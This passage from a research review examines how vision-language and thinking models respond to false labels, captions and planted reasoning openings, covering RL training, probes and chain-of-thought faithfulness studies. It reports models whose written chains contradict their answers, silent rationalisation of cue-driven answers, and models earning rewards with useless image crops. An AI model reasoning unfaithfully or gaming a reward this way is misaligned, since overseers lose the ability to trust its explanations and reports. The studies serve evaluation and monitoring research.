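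A label in the image may still enter the reasoning as text. The counts of restatements don't rule this out, because they cover objects and prompt sentences but not rendered text. Shi found that thinking models copy passages from an image into most of their chains, at least when those passages are the evidence. Once a model has copied a label, it can return to the word just as it returns to a sentence in the prompt. This might not make the chain noticeably longer, because writing "iPod" five times takes only a few tokens.

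The distractors in this comparison also differ in both form and content. The prompt sentences described plausible angles, lengths and theorems, and a careful solver might check whether they matter. There is much less to check in a single printed word. A caption that said only "iPod" might not lengthen the reasoning either, but it might get longer if the photograph included a printed paragraph explaining why the object is an iPod.

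Conflict within a picture can lengthen the reasoning. Bae and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background may suggest the wrong kind of bird, such as a seabird over land. Qwen's chains averaged 636 tokens when bird and background agreed and 830 when they conflicted. Two of the other three models also wrote more on the conflicting pictures, by over a third. This may be because the background bears on the answer, whereas a stray tyre does not.

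In this test, they prompted the models to reason from the bird's own features. This raised accuracy on conflicting pictures by 2 to 4 points in all four models. Reasoning chains became shorter in three models and longer in the fourth, so shorter chains alone can't explain the gain.

Other experiments in the paper also suggest that a long chain is often a symptom of difficulty. Shrinking the images, which left the model fewer image tokens, produced longer chains and more mistakes. Models apparently reason for longer when they can't see the image well. When Bae and colleagues asked for chains of up to 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, the models wrote considerably more than they did without that request, but accuracy barely changed. Gemini 3 Flash is a counterexample, since on the same images it was less accurate with its high thinking setting than with its low one. Extra reasoning can therefore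 reduce accuracy, but the length of a chain doesn't predict whether it will.

### Errors that thinking models make and recover from

If extra steps let a model recheck the image, thinking models should recover from more of their visual mistakes. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared four thinking models with three instruct models on visual puzzles, illustrated maths and questions that need specialist knowledge. They used GPT-4o to check each response for two kinds of visual error. Visual neglect is failing to use the image, as when a model reads the note and never considers the fruit. Visual hallucination is describing something that isn't there, as when a model calls the apple "a white device with a click wheel".

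The table gives the rate of each error and how often responses with that error still reached the correct answer. Multiplying the error rate by the percentage of those responses that were wrong gives the share of all responses that contain the error and end in a wrong answer.

| | Thinking models, % | Instruct models, % |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with visual neglect | 36.0 | 47.4 |
| Correct despite neglect | 15.3 | 20.4 |
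| Neglect and a wrong answer | 30.5 | 37.7 |
| Responses with visual hallucination | 24.7 | 18.0 |
| Correct despite hallucination | 20.8 | 12.1 |
| Hallucination and a wrong answer | 19.6 | 15.8 |

The thinking models ignored the image less often than the instruct models, but they made more false statements about it. They recovered from those statements more often, but not often enough to make up for the larger number. Their advantage on neglect came from avoiding it, since they were worse than the instruct models at recovering once they had ignored the image. In the apple example, this suggests that a thinking model is more likely to consider the fruit at all, but will seldom return to it after basing its reasoning on the note.

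Responses that made accurate claims about the image were correct 87.8% of the time, compared with 26.9% for those that made inaccurate ones. Responses that mentioned the image at all were correct about as often as those that didn't.

Thinking models also corrected themselves more often than the other models, in roughly 21 to 55% of responses compared with 3 to 15%, depending on the test. Among responses with at least one error, including those from text-only models, the recovery rate was 39 percentage points higher when the model corrected itself. It is unclear whether the corrections caused the recoveries, because a model that is close to the right answer may notice mistakes more easily.

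The visual figures need particular caution. GPT-4o, the judge, was given the correct answer, which could have made it more likely to fault the reasoning behind wrong answers. The paper lists its other inputs as the question and the response, and doesn't mention the image. The agreement checks the paper describes in most detail used text-only models. One of the thinking models also had no instruct counterpart in the comparison, so some of the differences may be between model families.

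### Reading a conflict from the model's internal state

Words such as "wait" or "actually" show only the doubt expressed in a model's written output. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, looked for signs of conflict in a model's internal state as it wrote. Their questions set the image against text, the image against general knowledge, or text against general knowledge. The conflicting text was separate from the image in the prompt.

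They distinguish a conflict in the input from an active conflict, in which the model relies on incompatible claims in its reasoning chain. When the image and text disagreed, 82% to 90% of chains contained an active conflict, depending on the model. The conflicting passages made up only about 2 to 3% of the tokens, so the outcome of a long chain can depend on a sentence or two even when nearly all of it is consistent.

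The image–text questions also produced the longest chains in all three models. Llama-3.2V-11B-cot averaged 1,769 tokens on them, compared with 327 when the image contradicted general knowledge. That fits Bae and colleagues' finding about text in the prompt, although Tang and colleagues used different questions for each type of conflict.

They trained a linear probe to detect active conflicts. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state at a given token. This one labels each token as having no conflict or one of the three types of conflict. When scored over whole passages, it separated each class from the others with an AUC of 93 to 99%. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random example of the class above a random example from outside it. The probe was much weaker on single tokens, and one probe missed 47% of the tokens in conflicting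 passages. The signal was strongest in the middle-to-late layers, around layers 15 to 22 in the two 7-billion-parameter models.

A probe may detect a conflict from information that the model itself doesn't use. Tang and colleagues tried three ways to influence the outcome: shifting the model's internal state in a chosen direction, using the probe to favour next words that were less likely to lead into conflict, and strengthening the image's influence on word choice. They found it easier to steer a model towards the source that was correct in their questions than towards the other one. When image and text disagreed, the correct source was the image.

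This is encouraging for cases like the apple, but it doesn't show that the model generally favours images over text. The image was always right in those questions, so a model that favours true claims would produce the same pattern as one that favours images. Photographs of medicine bottles whose labels don't match the pills would distinguish these two explanations, provided the label is the better evidence in some photographs and the pills are in others.

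Using the probe to guide word choice reduced the rate of active image–text conflict from 0.10 to 0.02 in R1-Onevision-7B and left it at 0.03 in the Llama model. Strengthening the image's influence instead raised the Llama model's rate from 0.03 to 0.15. A low conflict rate doesn't mean the answer is correct, because a chain that follows the caption from its first sentence and never mentions the fruit contains no conflict.

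### Looking at the image again

A system could use a detector like this to decide when to recheck the image. The simplest way is to insert the image again. After a chain of 4,000 tokens, another 1,000 image tokens would raise the image's uniform share from 20% to 33%. But reversing the dilution may not help much, since showing the image again barely helped with Zhang's spatial questions in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*. The model also needs a cue to look for something specific.

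*Look on Demand* therefore splits the work between two models. A language model without access to the image does the reasoning, and when it lacks a fact, it sends a question to a vision-language model, which replies in text. The language model adds the reply to its chain, then either sends another question or gives its answer. On M3CoT, a test of multi-step visual reasoning, this method scored 45.7%, compared with 43.6% when the vision-language model answered directly. Accuracy dropped to 40.0% when the language model could send only one question and to 40.1% when it had to plan all its questions in advance. More looking didn't help in itself, since forcing a fixed number of steps gave 42.7% and took three times as long.

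If the prompt included a false caption, this arrangement would resemble a series of image descriptions made without seeing the caption, as long as the reasoner kept the caption's claim out of its questions. It wouldn't hide a label that appears on the apple in the image.

Other systems let one model crop or enlarge parts of the picture as it reasons. Running these tools takes time, so Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*, trained a model to do without them. They converted the crops from existing examples into a fixed vocabulary of visual codes and taught the model to write these codes among the words of its reasoning. They also rewarded it for using the codes on questions that depend on visual detail and avoiding them on others. The system processed 1.7 to 3.6 times as many questions in a given time as systems that call tools. But the model now generates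 its close-ups instead of copying them from the photograph, so the text it has already written might affect what they show.

The main results of *Look on Demand* and of Chen and colleagues come from ordinary tests of science, maths and perception, so they don't show whether looking again helps against a false label. If the model can crop the image, the effect would probably depend on what it crops. Cropping to the fruit alone removes the note, much as a mask would, while cropping to the note removes the fruit and enlarges the word "iPod". A model that has just written "there is a note on the object" may well crop to the note.

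## Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason

Thinking models write long chains of reasoning without a special prompt because their developers trained them to. Much of that training uses reinforcement learning, and how it affects a model's answer about the labelled apple depends on what the training rewards.

### From eight attempts to one update

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, used it to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open instruct model, on questions about counting and spatial relations. For each question, the training goes as follows:

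1. The model writes eight responses, each with a chain and an answer. They differ because the model picks each word at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A program scores the responses. A correct answer in the required format earns 1, a wrong answer in that format earns 0.1, and anything else earns 0.
3. The program compares each score with the rest of the group, which gives the response's advantage.
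4. The model's parameters shift slightly, so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

With G responses and rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In simplified form, the update then increases

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\log P_\theta(y_i \mid I, q)$$

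where θ stands for the model's parameters and yᵢ is the whole response, chain included. The full method also limits how much a single update can change the probabilities.

Suppose six of eight responses correctly answer "apple" and two answer "iPod", all in the right format. The mean reward is 0.775 and the standard deviation is 0.39, so each correct response has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. Every word in a response gets that response's advantage. If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

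### Reading and looking earn the same reward

Suppose a training photograph shows an apple with a correct note that reads "apple". One reasoning chain describes a round red fruit with a stem, another copies the note, and both lead to the answer "apple". Both responses receive a reward of 1, although copying the note would give the wrong answer if the note were false. This is an argument about the reward, not an experimental finding.

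Let ρ be the share of chains that rely on the text, and f the share of training items in which the text is false. Let p_read be the accuracy of reading when the text is true, and p_look the accuracy of looking at the object. If reading always fails when the text is false, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \rho\,(1-f)\,p_{\text{read}} + (1-\rho)\,p_{\text{look}}$$

Relying more on the text raises accuracy, and therefore the average reward, as long as

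$$f < 1 - \frac{p_{\text{look}}}{p_{\text{read}}}$$

If a model is right 98% of the time when it reads true text and 90% of the time when it looks at the image, training favours reading unless the text is false in more than about 8% of the items. If the text is always true and both methods are equally accurate, training favours neither, and the model may keep using whichever method it relied on before training.

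The calculation assumes that the model relies on text equally often for every image. A model that detects disagreement between the text and the image could follow true notes and ignore false ones, and even a few conflict trials in the training data would reward this. The argument also matters only if the training images contain text that reveals the answer, as charts and labelled diagrams often do and street scenes seldom do.

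The reward in step 2 also doesn't depend on whether the answer follows from the chain. If the chain concludes "iPod" but the model answers "apple", the model still gets the full reward of 1. Training could therefore improve a model's answers while its chains become a worse guide to them.

### Five trained models without their chains

Zhao and colleagues tested five models that other researchers had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All five were trained partly with reinforcement learning, but the details varied. For example, ViGoRL-Spatial learned to tie its reasoning to positions in the image, while Vision-R1 first imitated about 200,000 worked solutions.

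One experiment replaced the reasoning with "Okay let's see. This should be the final answer." The table shows simple averages over five tests of spatial relations and counting, calculated from the paper's results. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B averages 72.4% on these tests.

| Model | With its own chain, % | Chain suppressed, % | Suppressed minus original Qwen, points | Own chain minus suppressed, points |
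|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceR | 71.6 | 72.3 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Video-R1 | 68.7 | 68.4 | −4.0 | +0.3 |
| Vision-R1 | 69.2 | 68.6 | −3.8 | +0.6 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 72.3 | 72.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | 71.3 | 73.5 | +1.1 | −2.2 |

The last two columns roughly separate the effects of the training and of writing a chain. On these tests, neither helped much. None of the five models averaged higher than the original when it wrote its own chain, and ViGoRL-Spatial did better without one. Much of that difference comes from one test with only about 310 multi-step questions, where suppressing the chain raised SpaceR's accuracy by 6.2 points and ViGoRL-Spatial's by 5.2. These results don't match the paper's discussion, which names Video-R1 and Vision-R1 as the models that changed most.

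The reasoning chains made the models more confident. When Zhao and colleagues suppressed the chains, the models spread their probability more widely over possible answers, even where accuracy rose. A thinking model's confidence after a long chain is therefore weak evidence that the chain helped.

### False captions and false openings

Those questions contained no misleading text. In two further experiments, Zhao and colleagues picked a wrong option at random for each question and wrote accompanying text to support it.

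A question might ask where a cat is relative to a sofa. In one experiment, a false caption before the question said the cat was to the left. In the other, the model's own reasoning chain began with the false claim, and the model had to continue from there.

Both kinds of text lowered accuracy considerably, as Zhao and colleagues show in graphs. They found the same pattern in InternVL3-8B and a model built from it. They also tried three sets of more general questions, some of which resemble the apple example. One of these questions asks which cartoon character is on a clock, with a caption that wrongly names SpongeBob. On two of the three sets, several models failed almost completely when given false openings.

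The content of the captions caused the drop in accuracy. An empty caption ("This is an image.") barely changed accuracy, and a true one raised it. Adding a hedge such as "but I could be wrong" reduced both the harm from false captions and the benefit from true ones. A model that checked the caption against the image would have no reason to abandon a true caption because of a hedge.

When Zhao and colleagues added the option "I'm not sure", the five models chose it for 0.3% to 9.9% of questions with a false caption and 0.6% to 8.1% of questions without one, so the models weren't just unsure which source to trust.

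### Right answers after wrong chains

To measure answer–chain consistency, Zhao and colleagues gave each response to a language model, Qwen3-32B, and asked whether the chain's final conclusion matched the answer. Two other judge models gave the same verdict as Qwen in 89% to 94% of cases, depending on the test. Zhao and colleagues call this consistency faithfulness but make clear that it isn't a measure of causal faithfulness.

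In one response, the model's chain concluded that there was one curtain, but the model then chose the correct option, two. After false openings, many right answers likewise followed chains that supported a different option. The models that resisted false openings best were also the least consistent, even on unaltered questions.

The probability SpaceR gave to the correct option on the original question predicted very well whether it would withstand a false opening to its reasoning chain (AUC 0.945). The AUC was only 0.611 for VLAA-Thinker and 0.637 for Vision-R1, and a false opening pushed the probability they gave to the correct option close to zero. SpaceR seems to resist because its answer depends little on what its chain contains, whereas the other two models follow their chains even when the chains are wrong.

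A model that ignores a false chain can answer correctly without correcting the chain. A model like SpaceR might write that the object is an iPod and still answer "apple". The answer would count as accurate, but the explanation would misinform anyone who relied on it. Responses to false captions were more consistent, and the correct ones often came from chains that ignored the caption entirely.

### Closed models

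Zhao and colleagues ran the same tests on o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which are available only through their developers' services. These models lost less accuracy to misleading text than the other models tested, and their answers agreed with their chains of thought much more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on every test.

These models still made mistakes when they tried to reconcile the image with the caption. One model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to make the image fit the caption. The two Gemini models sometimes pointed out the conflict, but then followed the image in some cases and the caption in others.

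The comparison with closed models isn't exact. Researchers can't write the opening of a closed model's chain, so Zhao and colleagues put the false opening in the prompt and firmly told the model to continue from it. A false opening there may be easier to resist than one already in the model's own response. They also left out cases in which a closed model returned no answer. Finally, they judged the chains that the prompt asked the models to write in their replies, which may not match any hidden reasoning.

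The paper attributes the gap to a shortcoming in how researchers currently train open models with reinforcement learning. The closed models' results show that the tasks are solvable. But these models may also differ from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in size and earlier training, so the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

### Adding false text to the training

The models that Zhao and colleagues trained themselves provide better evidence, because the researchers could follow each one during training. The first version of the training used about 32,000 spatial questions and 15,000 counting questions. A second version added 2,100 geometry problems. A third also added captions and openings of reasoning chains to the spatial and counting questions. Those questions each had a 10% chance of getting a true caption, 10% a false caption, 10% a true opening and 10% a false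 opening. The other 60% were unchanged.

The training data includes true captions because a model that saw only false ones could learn to reject captions without looking at the image. When half the captions are true, following them is right only half the time, so looking at the image works better if it gives the right answer more than half the time.

After this training, the model was almost as accurate with false captions as with no captions, while the models trained without added text still did much worse when a caption was false. Accuracy with false openings improved less, even though the training included them too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models strongly tend to continue a reasoning chain once it has begun, but can treat a caption as optional background.

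Consistency, however, generally fell as training went on, even on questions without added text, and including false text in the training didn't stop the decline. One would expect this if the reward depends only on the answer and the format.

According to the abstract, training can also erode robustness, but the results for these runs are more mixed. Consistency declined most clearly, while accuracy with misleading text rose steadily during training in every condition, although without the added captions it stayed well below accuracy on ordinary questions.

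Zhao and colleagues then changed the reward to give credit only if the answer was correct and the chain supported it. This kept answers and chains consistent. But when they combined the new reward with the added captions and openings, the model relied on following the true ones and didn't learn to tell true from false. This may be because a response that copies a true caption is almost automatically both correct and consistent, while after a false opening the model has to argue against its own first sentences to get any reward.

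They conclude that rewards of this kind can't produce both robustness and consistency unless the model can already tell good information from bad. One starting model is limited evidence for such a strong claim, especially since they report that runs differing only in their random seed sometimes varied more than runs with different training data.

### Rewarding visual steps

A reward could encourage the model to look at the image again instead of checking whether the answer follows from the chain. For example, some models that can crop the image are rewarded during training for doing so. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines two of them, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. Both are rewarded for including visual steps, whether or not a crop shows the right thing.

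Liu, Pan and colleagues replaced the model's crops with crops of the wrong region while keeping the written reasoning the same. In a separate test, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the text. They measured each effect as a change in accuracy:

$$\text{effect} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{after the change}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{before it}}$$

Accuracy changed a lot when the text was wrong but barely changed when the crops were wrong. The paper's explanation is that a model can earn the reward with useless crops by working out the answer from its text. The crops then make the reasoning look better grounded in the image than it is.

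The test shows that the models made little use of the crops, but it doesn't show that they ignored the image, because the original picture was still in their input. The two changes also differ in strength, since incorrect text can state a wrong answer outright, whereas a crop of the wrong region may show only irrelevant background.

Their remedy rewards crops when GPT-4o can answer the question from them alone, and smaller crops score higher as long as they are sufficient. This would help with the photograph of the apple with the "iPod" note, because GPT-4o would answer wrongly from a crop of the note and correctly from a crop of the fruit. But if the note in a training photograph reads "apple", a crop of the note also gives the right answer, and it is probably smaller than a crop of the fruit. The reward for small crops could then teach the model to zoom in on labels. Whether this happens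 in practice is an open question, since the method targets ordinary questions about fine detail.

### Training on nothing but conflicts

In *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models on a dataset in which each question assumes something that the image contradicts. For example, one question is "What color is the ball?", paired with a photograph of a dog surfing that contains no ball. The conflicting text is the user's question, so it counts as accompanying text.

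They trained five open models on questions of this kind. A language model scored each response +1 if its meaning matched a reference answer, such as one explaining that there is no ball, and −1 if it didn't. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that responses to 2,000 test questions accepted something that wasn't in the image. The prompt was an instruction to check whether the image contained the things mentioned, and fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the reference answers.

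| Model | Untrained, % | Prompt, % | Fine-tuning, % | Reinforcement learning, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 7B | 70.6 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 57.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 83.6 | 84.7 | 52.3 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 67.0 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 40.6 | 60.0 | 32.8 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 48.0 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 20.5 |

Reinforcement learning gave the lowest rate of accepting the false premise in every model, using 1,000 training examples compared with 10,000 for fine-tuning. GPT-4o, without this training, accepted the false premise 57.0% of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model defer to text less when deferring never earns a reward.

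During training, InstructBLIP's responses suddenly grew to the maximum length and filled with repeated, irrelevant text, which can lower the rate without improving the answers. The model's average quality score fell from 1.85 to 1.48 out of 4.

Every question in the dataset has a false premise, so a model could also do well by rejecting whatever it is asked about. Tests on ordinary questions partly check for this. Qwen2-VL 7B's scores hardly changed on most of these tests, so it can't have learned to reject everything, but InstructBLIP lost about three quarters of its score on two of them. A mixture of true and false premises, like the mixture of captions Zhao and colleagues used, would test this more directly.

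The study also doesn't show whether reasoning helps. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary instruct models and changed which answers the models learned to give, but didn't train them to reason at length first. The training limited responses to 128 tokens, too few for a long chain of reasoning.

### A thinking model on words in an image

None of these training studies used misleading text in the image. *What Color Is the Text?* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did, with a harder version of the Stroop task. Its words and inks come from a list of 59 colours, such as denim and copper, and the question is also written in the image.

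The paper lists both Gemini 3 Flash and a thinking version among its models, but the full results have a row only for the thinking version. The main table repeats the same figures under the ordinary version's name, so the two can't be compared to see what thinking changed. The results do show how a thinking model responds when the word is harder to read. The table gives label-following rates for pairs of fairly similar colours.

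| Model | Normal word, % | Mirrored, % | Upside down, % | Letters reversed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 14.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0 | 14.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 28.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 53.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| GLM-4.5v | 13.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The thinking model followed the normal word less than most of the other models did. But distorting the word made the thinking model follow it more often and the others follow it less. In one published example, the thinking model worked out a flipped word and then answered with the colour it named. Reasoning can therefore help a model read a misleading word it might otherwise have missed. This could matter if the note on the apple is at an odd angle or partly covered.

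This result comes from only one model, and the effect nearly disappears for colour pairs that are easier to tell apart, where the model's rate was at most 1.0%. Accuracy was also very low throughout (8.5% for the thinking model on the normal words), largely because models tend to output "blue" when the benchmark's correct answer is "denim".

The researchers compared three open instruct models' answers with and without a step-by-step prompt. On the easier pairs, the prompt lowered the label-following rate, which is how often a model repeated the written word, from 44.5% to 13.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 36.5% to 25.0% for Gemma-3-4B, and from 66.0% to 15.5% for InternVL3.5-8B. But accuracy at naming the ink colour rose by no more than 4 points, because the models mostly gave other wrong colours instead.

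### Thinking on and off in the same model

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 with thinking on and off. The study provides indirect evidence about false labels, because its images are optical illusions and any false claim is in the prompt. For example, the prompt might include a claim that the bottom line is slightly longer than the other, followed by a question about which line looks longer "even so".

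Some images had no illusion, so the two lines were equal and looked equal. When Sonnet said one line was longer on these images, its answer matched the false claim 84% of the time, with thinking on or off. On images with an illusion, the models' answers tended to follow the illusion rather than the claim. Sonnet thus seems to use a false claim mainly when the image gives it no reason to prefer either line, and thinking didn't change that.

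Thinking helped more with questions about physical facts, but only for Haiku, the weaker model. When the prompt asked which line was actually longer, Haiku gave the illusory answer 13% of the time without thinking and 3% with it. Sonnet did so less than 1% of the time either way. On images where one side really was 10% larger, Haiku was right 77% of the time without thinking and 100% with it, while Sonnet was already right 99% of the time without thinking.

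For the runs with thinking on, Watanabe also raised the effort setting from low to high, because lower settings produced almost no thinking. Even then, Sonnet produced thinking in only 31% of its calls, compared with 99% for Haiku, so Sonnet's results with thinking on come mostly from answers given without thinking.

### Why matched pairs don't settle it

Comparing the instruct and thinking versions of a model does not isolate the effect of writing a chain, because the versions differ in other ways too. A thinking version is usually trained on long worked solutions and problems with checkable answers, and an instruct version on more direct responses. Either kind of data could change how a model treats a caption or interprets an ambiguous question, even if it wrote no chain. So the chain may not explain all of the gap in Lai and Huang's tests with a false caption, where Qwen3-VL Instruct scored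 77.8% and Qwen3-VL Thinking scored 41.7%.

Shi gave the thinking model an empty reasoning chain, which keeps the parameters the same. But this can underestimate how well the model would do without reasoning, because its training may have included few empty chains. A model with an official thinking switch avoids this problem if its developers trained it in both modes and the switch changes nothing else.

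For false labels, the most informative test would combine these approaches by comparing an instruct version, a thinking version, and the thinking version with an empty chain on photographs like those in SCAM. If the two thinking conditions differed, the chain would probably be the cause. If the thinking version with an empty chain still differed from the instruct version, training would be the more likely cause. Each condition should also include true labels, because a model that has learned to distrust every label would do very well on false ones, like the apple's, and badly on true ones, like the medicine bottle's.

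## Whether the reasoning corrects the label or justifies it

Suppose a model is shown an apple with a note on it that says "iPod". If it answers "apple", it may have noticed the false label and rejected it, or it may never have read the note. If it answers "iPod", it may have trusted the note or mistaken the fruit for a music player. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers also read the model's written reasoning. They check whether the answer followed the cue (the note or anything else in the input that suggests a particular answer) and whether the reasoning mentioned the cue.

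### Four kinds of chain

These invented chains about the apple show the four possible outcomes:

| | Chain mentions the note | Chain doesn't mention the note |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "iPod" | "A note on the object reads 'iPod'. Labels usually identify products, so this is an iPod." | "The object is compact and glossy with smooth, rounded edges, like a portable music player. This is an iPod." |
| Answer "apple" | "The note reads 'iPod', but the object has a stem and no screen. This is an apple." | "The object is round and red with a short stem. This is an apple." |

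Only the chain that weighs the note against the stem corrects the label. The plain description of a round red object also leads to the right answer, but it doesn't show whether the model read the note. Both "iPod" chains justify the label. A reader can see what went wrong in the one that cites the note. The other is a silent failure, a wrong answer that follows a cue without mentioning it, and its description of rounded edges appears to be independent visual evidence.

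The table sorts chains by acknowledgement, meaning explicit mention of the cue, not by answer–chain consistency. A chain can mention the note, conclude that the object is an apple and still end in the answer "iPod". Readers can't judge causal faithfulness from the text alone. Even the chain that rejects the note could be unfaithful, if the model had recognised the apple before writing anything and never made the comparison the chain describes.

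### When a wrong answer may be an honest mistake

The chain about rounded edges looks like rationalisation, in which the text drives the answer and the chain gives other reasons for it. But the photograph may have been blurry, and the model might have called the red object an iPod even without the note. In that case, the chain would give the real reasons for a mistaken answer. Alternatively, the note may have changed how the model interpreted the image. That would still be rationalisation, because the text drove the answer, but it wouldn't imply that the model had recognised the apple.

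The simplest check is to remove the note and ask again, several times, because a model can write different chains for the same question. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, sampled ten responses with a misleading hint and ten without, and calculated

$$\text{total effect} = P(\text{hinted answer} \mid \text{hint}) - P(\text{hinted answer} \mid \text{no hint})$$

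If a model answers "iPod" in nine of ten attempts with the note and one of ten without it, the total effect is 0.8. The note accounts for about eight of the nine "iPod" answers, though this calculation can't be used to identify which eight.

The questions were maths problems contained entirely in an image, and the hint was accompanying text that named a wrong option. The researchers kept only problems that the model solved in more than half of its attempts without a hint, so misreading the image can't explain most of the errors. A hint attributed to a Stanford professor shifted answers more than one offered as the user's own guess. Most hints had a similar effect when placed in the image instead of the prompt, except for a subtle one worded like a line of debugging output, which had a larger effect in the image.

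Another test is to stop the reasoning early and make the model answer immediately. If "iPod" is already the most likely answer before the reasoning begins, but only when the note is present, then the visual reasons the model writes afterwards probably did not produce that answer.

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues took such early readings from 18 models on maths, physics and science questions. The models often favoured their final answer before the chain began or within its first few steps, and later steps mostly reinforced it, whether it was right or wrong. But on the maths problems, thinking models became steadily more accurate as the researchers kept more of the chain, while instruct models' accuracy hardly changed.

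They also counted how often a chain corrected an answer and how often it spoiled one:

$$\text{net gain} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected}}{\text{initially wrong answers}} - \frac{\text{right answers overturned}}{\text{initially right answers}}$$

Thinking models had the larger net gain, but in the Qwen3-VL thinking models the gain shrank as more of the problem moved from the text into the picture. This is discouraging because correcting a fruit's wrong label depends on looking at the fruit.

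A model can settle on an answer early without rationalising. If it recognises an apple immediately, for example, it settles early and then describes the fruit accurately. The early readings came from questions without misleading hints, so they don't show whether a false label fixes the answer before the reasoning starts.

Researchers can also edit the chain and check whether the answer changes, but Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) give two reasons for caution in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. The model might never have written the edited chain itself, so its response may be untypical. A hidden factor may also influence both the chain and the answer. For example, if the note affects the answer directly, editing the chain may not change the answer.

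### More acknowledgement and more errors

In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that mention a cue are also better at resisting it. They used questions about coloured polygons, recoloured objects in photographs, and the style or similarity of pictures. They added a mark on the image endorsing a wrong option, a hint in the accompanying text that did the same, or both. The object itself carried no false label.

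For item i, let Fᵢ be 1 if the model chose the wrong option that the cue endorsed, and 0 otherwise. Let Aᵢ be 1 if the chain explicitly referred to a cue, even to reject it. Repeating the suggested answer doesn't count. Over n items,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{targeted-error rate} &= \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} F_i\\
\text{silent-failure rate} &= \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} F_i\,(1 - A_i)
\end{aligned}
$$

The targeted-error rate is a label-following rate for any kind of cue, restricted to items that the model gets right without one. The two rates are related by

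$$\text{silent-failure rate} = \text{targeted-error rate} \times \left(1 - P(A = 1 \mid F = 1)\right)$$

Silent failures can therefore become rarer because the model makes fewer errors, or because it mentions the cue in more of them.

The main comparison used 50 polygon scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without cues:

| Outcome, number of scenes | Image mark only | Image mark and written hint |
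|---|---|---|
| Followed, cue mentioned | 4 | 43 |
| Followed, no cue mentioned | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted, cue mentioned | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted, no cue mentioned | 3 | 1 |

Adding the hint raised targeted errors from 88% to 98%, while silent failures fell from 80% to 12%. A developer who tracked only silent failures would have seen a large improvement and missed the rise in errors.

The number of errors with no mention of the mark didn't fall, either. It was 40 before and 41 with both cues. Of the 49 chains that ended in errors with both cues, 35 mentioned only the hint, three only the mark, five both and six neither. Silent failures fell because chains mentioned the new hint.

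The other models varied. Here are the same two rates as counts, with the image mark alone and then with both cues:

| Task and model | Scenes | Targeted errors | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons, Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 → 24 | 2 → 0 |
| Polygons, InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 → 33 | 4 → 0 |
| Polygons, Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 → 16 | 7 → 11 |
| Photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 → 57 | 19 → 49 or 50 |
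| Photographs, Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 2 |
| Photographs, InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 → 27 | 12 → 14 |
| Photographs, Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8 → 24 | 7 → 23 |

Targeted errors rose in every row, but silent failures fell in only two rows. On polygons, a mention of a cue in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning did little to indicate whether the model would follow it. With both cues present, the model mentioned at least one in all 48 chains, then followed the cues in 24 and resisted them in the other 24.

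Within a single condition, chains that mentioned a cue were usually more likely to follow it than chains that didn't. This held in 11 of 12 summaries across models, but removing one model reversed the direction in six of them. The association also doesn't show that mentioning a cue causes a model to follow it, since a conspicuous cue may be both easier to mention and harder to resist.

Silent failures also occur in recent closed models. GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 picture-comparison questions and never mentioned them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon questions but mentioned them every time. These runs used different procedures, so their results can't be used to rank the models.

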